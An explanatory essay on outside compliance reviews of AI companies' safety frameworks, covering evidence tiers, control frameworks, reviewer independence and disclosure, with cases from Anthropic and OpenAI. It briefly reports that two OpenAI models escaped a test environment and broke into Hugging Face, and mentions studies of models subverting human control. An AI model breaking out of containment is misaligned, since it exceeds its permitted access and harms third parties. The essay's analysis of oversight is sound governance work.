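# Third-party compliance reviews of frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

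## What a compliance review checks and what it leaves out

A safety framework is an AI company's policy for identifying, testing for and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable, or "frontier", AI systems. The usual concerns are help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Most frameworks set thresholds. The company names a dangerous capability, how it will test for it, and which safeguards it must have in place once a model reaches it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, piloted the first such policy that September.

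At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI organisations agreed to publish safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, and METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed twelve in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, NAVER, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one. Companies often revise their frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

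Hardly anyone can tell whether a company follows its published safety framework. If a team skips a test or switches on a safeguard late, the evidence is in internal reports and logs that customers, governments and rival companies never see. Even inside the company, directors, senior managers and employees on unrelated projects may know little more than the public about what the responsible teams did.

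Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, proposed in May of that year that companies bring in an independent outside party to check. Such reviews are already common in banking, nuclear power and aviation. The fourteen authors, led from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, include someone from METR, which they also list as a possible reviewer. They kept the proposal narrow. It concerns reviews that companies commission voluntarily, that outsiders carry out, and that test only whether the company keeps to its own framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission reviews of this sort, but the authors found no practical guidance on how to do one, so most of the paper works through six questions:

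1. Who could conduct the review?
2. What information could the reviewer consider?
3. How could the reviewer assess compliance?
4. What could the company disclose to outsiders?
5. Should a bad result delay the development or release of models?
6. When should reviews take place?

For each question the authors compare several options, and they leave the choice to the company.

### Compliance and its neighbours

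In a compliance review, the reviewer checks whether the company kept each commitment in its safety framework. A finding is a mismatch between what the framework says and what the company did. The review does not cover whether the commitments were sensible.

A good example of such findings is the list of shortfalls that Anthropic published in October 2024, after reviewing its own compliance following a year under its policy. The list is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing before it answers. In one domain, Anthropic had not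 designed its tests to establish the sixfold scaling buffer that the policy mentioned as a safety margin.

Anthropic judged that none of these departures had posed more than minimal risk. A three-day delay is trivial, but testing without proper elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. A compliance reviewer would record both as departures from the framework's text, and would need another standard to judge which one matters.

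That list came from an internal review, done by a company's own staff. They know the organisation better than outside reviewers do, but people outside the company have less reason to believe them. A company can use both kinds of review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that Anthropic's deployed models might act against their developers' intentions, and the company released one review by two of its own researchers and another by METR. Homewood and colleagues treat internal and outside reviews as complements, since a company that checks itself first can fix problems before it pays someone else to find them.

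An adequacy review instead assesses whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, are good enough to keep the risks acceptable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out part of such an assessment for METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was low, based on a chain of numbered claims, such as that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The METR reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or training. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". These findings do not establish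 whether Anthropic had kept its promises.

The two sometimes overlap. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* again agreed with the company that catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Crossing a threshold typically brings a framework's further commitments into force, so a compliance reviewer would sometimes have to judge whether a model had crossed one or accept the company's answer.

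A model evaluation is narrower and measures what one AI system can do. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to run a small number of tests of the model's ability to do AI research. METR also used 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and a staff interview that Anthropic provided. If a framework requires the company to run evaluations, the compliance reviewer checks that the company ran them on time and in the promised form, but need not repeat them.

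Audits are more formal and standardised than reviews, often check compliance with a law, and usually give stronger assurance, meaning justified confidence for people who cannot check for themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires independent compliance audits of certain online platforms and search engines. Homewood and colleagues chose the word "review" because their proposal concerns a standard a company sets for itself.

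### The case for compliance reviews

The case for compliance reviews rests on three premises: they lead companies to follow their frameworks more closely, give outsiders reason for trust, and inform boards and staff of what is going on.

The paper bases its claim about compliance on research into audits and behaviour at work. Neidermeyer and Neidermeyer reported in 2005 that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Later studies in the paper's bibliography link audits and safety leadership to greater accountability towards peers, managers and auditors. The paper adds that an outsider may notice failures the company has overlooked, and that employees may tell a reviewer things they have kept from senior management. Its source for the last point is a 2005 study by Tynan of how freely people speak to their superiors, which is at best a related question.

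None of these studies covered AI developers. I think their own examples suggest that the findings apply to AI developers better for some kinds of failure than for others.

Anthropic's 2024 lapses were mostly slips, such as a missed deadline and an omitted technique. The audit studies examined similar lapses, which people take more care to avoid when they expect a check. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights a more serious case, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic disclosed the gap after failing to notice it for a long time. An outside reviewer might have found it sooner, though there is no proof of this.

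Evidence that employees work harder under scrutiny is of little use in predicting whether a company will deliberately breach its framework. If leaders are tempted to release a model before the promised safeguards are ready because a competitor is about to launch, their decision depends on how much a bad finding would harm the company. Some of the research even gives reason to doubt that reviews improve behavior. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment with internal auditors, by Balafoutas and colleagues, as evidence that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and they note that a model launch or a rising company valuation could be such a reward. They also expect "review-time behavior", where staff change their habits around the date of a review and then drift back.

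The evidence that reviews reassure outsiders is weaker. The cited support for the view that people are more likely to trust independent findings is a 2012 study by Öhman and colleagues, which, as its title states, took the perspective of audit clients. The rest of the case is reasoning, some of it good. Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released, so proof that a rival keeps its safety promises could ease the pressure to cut corners. These benefits depend on the review being accurate. A false positive, which wrongly finds a company compliant, would make outsiders more confident without making them safer.

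The paper cites no studies of whether reviews benefit boards and staff, and it offers no evidence on whether directors would act on bad news. It describes a mechanism: directors and managers receive a detailed report, and employees can read a lightly redacted version under a confidentiality agreement. It is hard to dispute that a board with such a report knows more than a board without one, and many boards may lack an equivalent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for the role of internal audit in their frameworks.

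### A weak framework, perfectly kept

A company can fully comply with a safety framework that promises very little. Suppose the framework says that the company "may consider" a pause in development "as appropriate". A model shows dangerous capabilities, and managers meet, consider a pause, decide against it and release the model. The reviewer finds the minutes of the meeting and reports full compliance. The finding is correct because the company kept its word, but it provides almost no information about safety.

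Real frameworks come close to this. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, giving a score and written reasoning for each. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause.

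Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment appears in the text, and did not measure its quality or whether anyone keeps it. Their criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and several of them had helped write the earlier paper that set out those criteria. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a company manages 18% of its risk. The finding about vague language is more reliable, since readers can check the quoted passages. They conclude that such wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments, which is a direct problem for compliance reviews.

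Critics can also argue that if a public verdict depends only on whether a company keeps its promises, the easiest way to earn a good one is to promise less. Precise deadlines and numerical margins give a company more ways to fail. For example, after missing a three-month interval by three days in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months. Its reason, that rushed testing produces worse results, may well be sound. But the same delay would comply with the new policy, and a reviewer who checks only compliance would have no grounds to object.

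Larger revisions raise the same difficulty. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a dispute over version 3 of the policy, issued in February 2026. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the company had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A compliance review could not settle that argument because it would start from whichever version was in force.

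Homewood and colleagues concede that reviews of very vague commitments could become "mere box-ticking exercises". They suggest that companies replace optional clauses with if-then commitments, which state in advance what will trigger an action, and that reviewers list every commitment too vague to test. Listing them seems more useful with a reluctant company, because vagueness would then be reported as a defect instead of helping the company pass. The list would not include commitments that are clear but far too modest.

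Judging whether a clear promise is too weak requires an adequacy review. The best reply to the critics is that the two kinds of review depend on each other. An adequacy reviewer's judgement that certain safeguards are sufficient means little if the company has not switched them on. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of its risk report, so any factual error in the company's account of its own monitoring could have passed into their assessment. A compliance reviewer with access to the underlying records could catch such errors wherever the framework makes a commitment about monitoring.

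Homewood and colleagues left adequacy reviews to separate work, so a company that follows their proposal can commission a compliance review alone. If it then publishes only the favourable result, readers may take "compliant" to mean "safe", and the company still has an incentive to write a modest framework.

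## What evidence the reviewer sees and how compliance is judged

Before a review starts, someone must decide which records the reviewer may see and how to turn the framework's promises into tests. Access to records largely determines whether the reviewer finds a breach. The tests matter most where the promises are vague, and this vagueness is the main difficulty with today's frameworks.

### Four tiers of evidence

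Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four tiers and rate how confidential each source is. The tiers run from documents about how a company intends to govern itself to data from its models and computer systems.

| Tier | Examples | What a reviewer can learn | What a reviewer may miss | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Public reports, organisation charts, signed statements by managers, board minutes | Who is responsible, and what the board discussed and decided | Whether anyone did the work | Public to medium |
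| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails, interviews with the people who run a process | Whether a process exists, and who approved what and when | Unwritten habits and workplace culture | Low to medium |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, message threads, following a task from start to finish, questions to outside parties | How staff carry out the process in practice | Facts about models that only tests or logs can confirm | Low to high |
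| Technical | Evaluation results, system logs, monitoring dashboards, the reviewer's own tests, model weights | Whether safeguards are running and models behave as the company claims | Why people made a decision | High, except for public access to models |

A review based on structural evidence alone takes few resources and is safe, because senior staff can answer most requests and the reviewer never accesses a live system. But the reviewer mostly learns what senior people intended or heard from others, and the paper concedes that this gives limited assurance. The paper still offers this as its minimalist option. Its middle option adds procedural evidence and staff interviews, and its fullest option uses all four tiers.

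The confidentiality ratings are a poor guide to how useful a source is. Questions to outside parties are rated low, but they can give the reviewer evidence that the company did not write. For example, if a company claims to have consulted a biosecurity expert, the reviewer can ask the expert. The ratings are also hard to apply to some important documents. Internal reports, including reports of experiments, are rated low in confidentiality, while evaluation results are rated high. A report on a model's dangerous capabilities falls into both categories, so a company could cite the ratings to justify sharing or withholding it.

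### Three ways to judge compliance

The simplest method is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it. The reviewer marks it pass or fail, or uses a middle grade such as "partially compliant". Readers can match each grade to a sentence in the framework, and nobody has to pay for a separate set of tests. But two competent reviewers could grade the same vaguely worded commitment differently.

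A control framework takes more work. The company, or a firm it hires, turns each commitment into objectives, the outcomes that must hold for the company to keep it. It then lists the controls that support each objective and adds any that are missing. The reviewer tests a random selection and notes deviations. Homewood and colleagues give a mock objective that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) should stay accurate after release. Their five controls for it include naming two staff members to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter.

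Finance and technology companies already use control frameworks, so there are standards to borrow from. Under the controls in the mock example, however, a company could name two monitors, hold every meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case, because the controls check whether activities took place, not whether they achieved the objective.

A process maturity framework grades how well developed each process is, usually on five levels. For a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capability thresholds, level one means the company makes few forecasts or none. Level three means it makes them consistently, under a fully described process, and uses them in management decisions. Level five means its forecasts are consistently as good as those of the best forecasters. Companies often set level three as the target. The authors think this method probably goes beyond what a compliance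 review needs, because the company must define several levels when only one decides compliance. They recommend control frameworks for their more demanding options, starting with a light version.

### A worked example

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. Under this version, when tests suggested that a model was safely below a dangerous capability threshold, staff wrote a capability report to make that case. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then made the decision. Anthropic promised that "in general" it would seek feedback from internal and external experts on the report and the two executives' conclusions, to improve its later methods. It also promised to share the decision, the report and the feedback with its board and a separate governing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before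 deployment.

In this invented example, the objective could be for experts inside and outside the company to comment on each capability report, and for the company to use their comments. Four controls could support this objective.

| Control | Evidence | Result with all four tiers | Result with structural evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sends each full report to a qualified outside expert | The email to the expert (procedural); the expert's own account (operational) | Fail: the expert received only a short summary | Apparent pass: managers signed a statement that they consulted an expert |
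| Two employees who did not run the tests comment in writing | Their comments (procedural); interviews (operational) | Pass | Apparent pass: the same signed statement |
| The testing team answers each comment and makes agreed changes before the next round | A log of comments (procedural); the settings of the next tests (technical) | Fail: the log marks a change as made, but the team used the old settings | No evidence |
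| The board and the Trust receive the feedback before deployment | Dated minutes (structural); the deployment log (technical) | Pass | Apparent pass: the minutes record the feedback, but no log confirms the deployment date |

With access to all four tiers of evidence, the reviewer would report partial compliance. The company sought internal feedback and informed its governing bodies, but the outside expert never saw the full report, and the testing team did not make a change it had recorded as done.

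A careless reviewer with only structural evidence would find the company compliant, a false positive. A careful reviewer would report that managers claim to have kept the commitment and that nobody has tested the claim. Adding procedural evidence would probably reveal the short summary, because it is attached to the email. It would not reveal the old test settings, because the log is wrong. Homewood and colleagues therefore warn that a control framework may be unsuitable for a review limited to structural sources.

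### How much confidence the evidence supports

Even with all four tiers, nearly everything the reviewer examines comes from the company. The only exception in the example is the outside expert's account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify.

At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system's properties. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on company statements and an assessment of risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule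 out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The tiers sort evidence by type, while the levels also depend on how much the auditor takes on trust, so the two do not match one to one. For example, METR got technical evidence from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 but took the benchmark scores on trust from Anthropic. A compliance review with all four tiers of evidence probably comes closest to level 2. It would fall well short of level 4 because a determined company could still forge a log or coach its staff.

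### When the wording is the problem

Better access does not settle a disagreement about what a company promised. In the worked example, the first control applies to every report, while Anthropic promised outside feedback only "in general". If the company had skipped the outside expert for one model in five, it would have failed the control but could still argue that it had kept the promise. Homewood and colleagues quote a looser clause from a 2025 version of the policy, under which Anthropic "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, so no record could show a breach of it.

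Later wording is only slightly easier to test. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to "usually" seek outside feedback on its risk reports. It publishes these every three to six months, so a yearly review would cover two to four of them. If there are only two, it is hard to say whether "usually" requires Anthropic to seek feedback on one or both.

A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex centered on a similar problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table of capability thresholds, the risks they create and the safeguards they call for. For a model with "High" cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes protections against misalignment during large-scale internal use. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, appears in the risk column but not in the safeguards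 column.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had not put the misalignment safeguards in place, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which its tests and internal experts had not found in this one. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. It also acknowledged having no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relying on substitutes.

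Both readings have some support in the text. The risk column describes the danger of a misaligned model only in connection with autonomy, which supports OpenAI's reading. But a separate entry on long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever an autonomous model is High in any main category, so the requirement under cybersecurity would add little on OpenAI's reading.

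A reviewer could have learned much of what mattered from public documents. OpenAI stated in the system card that its internal monitoring, which did not work in real time, would be inadequate for such a safeguards report. If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI had probably breached it. Internal records might have shown whether the model had long-range autonomy, but not whether the framework required the safeguards only for models that had it.

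A control framework would have been more useful than more evidence. If OpenAI had written a control for this commitment in 2025, it would have had to say whether autonomy was a condition before it knew which answer would favor a launch. It could still have chosen the lenient answer, but everyone would have judged the release against the same rule.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argued that the attack clearly showed long-range autonomy, so the safeguards were required even under OpenAI's reading. Whether the models showed long-range autonomy is a question of fact that a reviewer with internal access could investigate.

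Specific promises are even easier to check. In a separate framework published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that no tiers appeared in the system cards for three later releases. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. A reviewer would only have to ask for the tiers to find out whether OpenAI had assigned them internally.

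Companies can also narrow what counts as a breach. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safety measures, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Missing a goal does not breach the policy, but failing to report the miss does, because Anthropic promises updates on whether it achieves its goals. Similarly, it commits to either keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in its risk reports or report noteworthy deviations. A compliance reviewer would therefore spend more time on whether Anthropic reported its conduct accurately and less on the conduct itself.

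Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company will not keep. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. An outside reviewer could usefully check those self-assessments, even where the company has not promised to meet the goal.

### What access costs

The most serious drawback is the risk of leaks. A reviewer may learn about security weaknesses, training methods and unreleased products. Anyone who stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could run it without the company's safeguards. Homewood and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Benaroch, which found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count covers third parties in general and isn't compared with the number of companies that gave outsiders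 access, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers cause leaks.

The proposed ways to protect the company's secrets come from other sensitive industries. The company can log every file a reviewer opens, limit each reviewer to the material their task requires, keep the most sensitive papers in a supervised room, and vet reviewers as it vets new staff. Brundage and colleagues add that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. But the reviewer would then have to trust the summary.

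Reviews also take up staff time. Managers negotiate the terms, employees give interviews and lawyers check what the company discloses. Homewood and colleagues don't estimate the total cost, but they note that even a narrow review has some fixed costs, which are hardest on small companies. They suggest appointing one contact person to coordinate the work.

Employees who withhold information are harder to deal with, since the reviewer may never know what they left out. Some will fear retaliation or breaching their confidentiality agreements, and others will doubt that speaking up changes anything. If they expect a reviewer to read their messages, they may move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Anonymous surveys, private interviews and whistleblower protections should help. Another proposal, paying bonuses for compliance, seems risky because it gives employees a shared reason to hide problems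 if the bonus depends on a good result.

Companies also have legal reasons for caution, because a review showing that a company knew of a danger and did little about it could help to establish negligence. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A detailed compliance report would be valuable evidence in a case like this, so a company's lawyers may prefer a vague one.

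### When to hold a review

A company can commission a review whenever it likes, which suits a first attempt but lets it pick a time when it expects to do well. Fixed intervals, usually a year, prevent this. A review can also follow a set trigger, such as a planned release or a serious incident. Staff who take more care during a review will then do so when the risk is highest. However, companies are likely to resist a check that could delay a launch. Homewood and colleagues recommend yearly reviews for both of their more demanding options. Anthropic has promised an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year.

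Events in 2026 suggest that a year between reviews is too long. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A January review would have covered none of them, and by the following January even the newest would have been in use for months. Anthropic had six successive versions of its policy in force between January and July. A reviewer covering that period would have to work out which version applied to each decision and adjust the controls to match.

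Brundage and colleagues propose periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly (such as governance and safety culture), extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of systems that change quickly. Auditors would also state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held. For example, a finding about outside feedback under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have lapsed on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 took effect.

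## Who reviews, who pays and what is published

Even with good evidence and clear tests, an accurate finding requires a reviewer who understands frontier AI and is willing to give a client bad news.

### Six kinds of reviewer

Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of reviewer on five criteria. The ratings are their own judgements from May 2025, each with a one-line reason.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
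|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accountants (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms (METR, Apollo Research) | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consultancies (McKinsey, Accenture) | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms (BABL AI, Holistic AI) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security auditors (NCC Group, Mandiant) | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
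| Law firms (Latham & Watkins, Freshfields) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four accounting firms rate high on everything except AI expertise. Evaluation firms know the models best, but the authors thought none had conducted a compliance review. The authors therefore suggest that a company hire a Big Four firm, which would bring in an evaluation firm as a subcontractor. The accountants would know how to sample records and document deviations, and the evaluators could tell whether a test was good enough to count as the one the company promised in its framework. Having a single lead firm also makes it clearer who is responsible for the result than separate contracts would.

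Using accounting firms as reviewers depends on their wanting the work. In 2017 the Big Four audited every company in the S&P 500, so a dozen AI developers would be a tiny market for them, and a badly mistaken review could damage their reputation.

The other candidates have narrower strengths. AI audit firms mostly check applications built on other companies' models. Security auditors understand technical safeguards better than they understand boards and approval processes. Law firms have skilled interviewers, and attorney-client privilege may protect what they find. Privilege would appeal to a company worried about lawsuits, but it could keep the findings from everyone else.

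Events in 2026 have made some of the ratings outdated. Accenture agreed in September to test Anthropic's models and safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. A low rating for AI expertise no longer fits Accenture, though it may still fit other consultancies.

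METR has also gained experience useful to a compliance reviewer. Besides reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, it helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face and read thousands of log entries, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. However, METR was not checking a company against its framework.

METR's medium rating for handling sensitive information still looks right. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

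### Independence and false positives

Independence is not among the five criteria. Homewood and colleagues discuss it as a reason why a review might give a false result. It has several parts, and a reviewer can have some of them without the others:

- Who chooses the reviewer, and who can replace it?
- Who pays?
- Does the reviewer do other business with the company?
- Do the people doing the review own shares in the company or have close ties to its staff?
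- Can the reviewer publish a finding that the company dislikes?

A paid reviewer can wrongly find a company compliant without anyone lying. Suppose an accounting firm asks for the test records of ten models and the company can find only eight. A manager says staff tested the other two models and mislaid the records, but staff had skipped both tests. The partner in charge could report a failure, but the company chose this firm, also buys consulting from it and can hire a competitor next year. The partner accepts the explanation, and the review finds the company compliant.

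Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients, especially in concentrated markets, and that small audit firms feel this pressure more because one client can supply much of their income. The market for frontier AI reviews is highly concentrated.

Their main counterargument is that companies usually want a respected auditor, so an auditor has reason to protect its reputation. They also cite Lennox and Pittman (2008) to support the view that collusion and fraud are less likely with Big Four firms. But reputation restrains a reviewer only if its mistakes come to light. A company with false accounts may eventually run out of money, while a skipped safety test may never have a visible consequence, and outsiders can't compare a confidential report with later events.

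Homewood and colleagues also recommend choosing a reviewer that does not sell the company other services, such as consulting or model evaluations. This is sensible, but it would rule out several obvious candidates. Anthropic announced that its partnership with Deloitte includes certifying 15,000 Deloitte professionals. It also formed a joint business group with Accenture, which planned to train about 30,000 staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Bain, another consultancy that Homewood and colleagues mention, has given Claude to its 19,000 employees and plans joint client work, according to Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026). The suggested pairing of accountants with evaluators would also conflict with the recommendation if the company already pays the evaluators to test its models.

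Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy includes some conflict-of-interest rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and everyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, so management does not have the final say. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

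These rules are fairly strong, but some of the wording is loose. They exclude teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that gets most of its income from them could qualify. They also don't specify whether a commercial partnership counts as a financial interest. The bigger problem is that the rules cover only reviews of risk reports, which assess Anthropic's reasoning about danger and are therefore closer to adequacy reviews. Anthropic also promises a separate compliance review in the policy, but the policy has no rules for selecting that reviewer.

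### Outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. IT之家 reports that Anthropic does not pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may comment publicly on whether they are justified (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026).

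These terms are better than an ordinary auditor's on payment and publication, but personal ties are a weaker point. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners, so the objection about authority is hard to answer.

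METR's published work from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research and was not a compliance review. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, a much wider power than the October terms describe. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

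The role could still grow into compliance work. In a September essay that Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei gives embedded evaluators the job of verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". Anthropic's announcement about Accenture describes a similar role, but the tasks it lists are tests of models and safeguards. Anthropic pays Accenture and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

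OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. None of them is doing a compliance review either:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice, as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward.
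- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access falls short of employee level. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the six-week project. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.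 Transluce can, however, report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction would seriously hamper a compliance review. If an engineer told a reviewer that a team had skipped a required test, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Unless the reviewer found other evidence, they could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the conclusions.

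The focus on models extends beyond these two companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm companies' claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A company could pass such an assessment while breaking promises about deadlines, approvals or reports to its board.

### What the company discloses

A company that commissions a compliance review can keep it secret. Staff may then speak more freely, and the board still learns something, but the public, customers and governments get no assurance.

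The company can instead announce that the review took place, with or without the overall result. Technology companies often advertise a security certificate but show the audit report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Nuclear plant operators may likewise disclose that the World Association of Nuclear Operators has reviewed their plants, while the findings stay private. An announcement without a result is of little use to the public. If the company decides whether to disclose the result after seeing it, even a good result is hard to interpret, because the company may not have mentioned earlier failures.

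A summary report gives all three groups the main findings and puts some pressure on the company to fix any problems. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write it, to reduce the risk that the company includes only flattering results. Readers still need to know which evidence the reviewer saw, or they may trust a limited review too much.

A detailed report adds the methods, individual findings and planned fixes. Customers can look up the parts that affect them, such as data security, and outsiders can later ask whether the company made the fixes. A detailed report also exposes more secrets, so companies will want to redact it.

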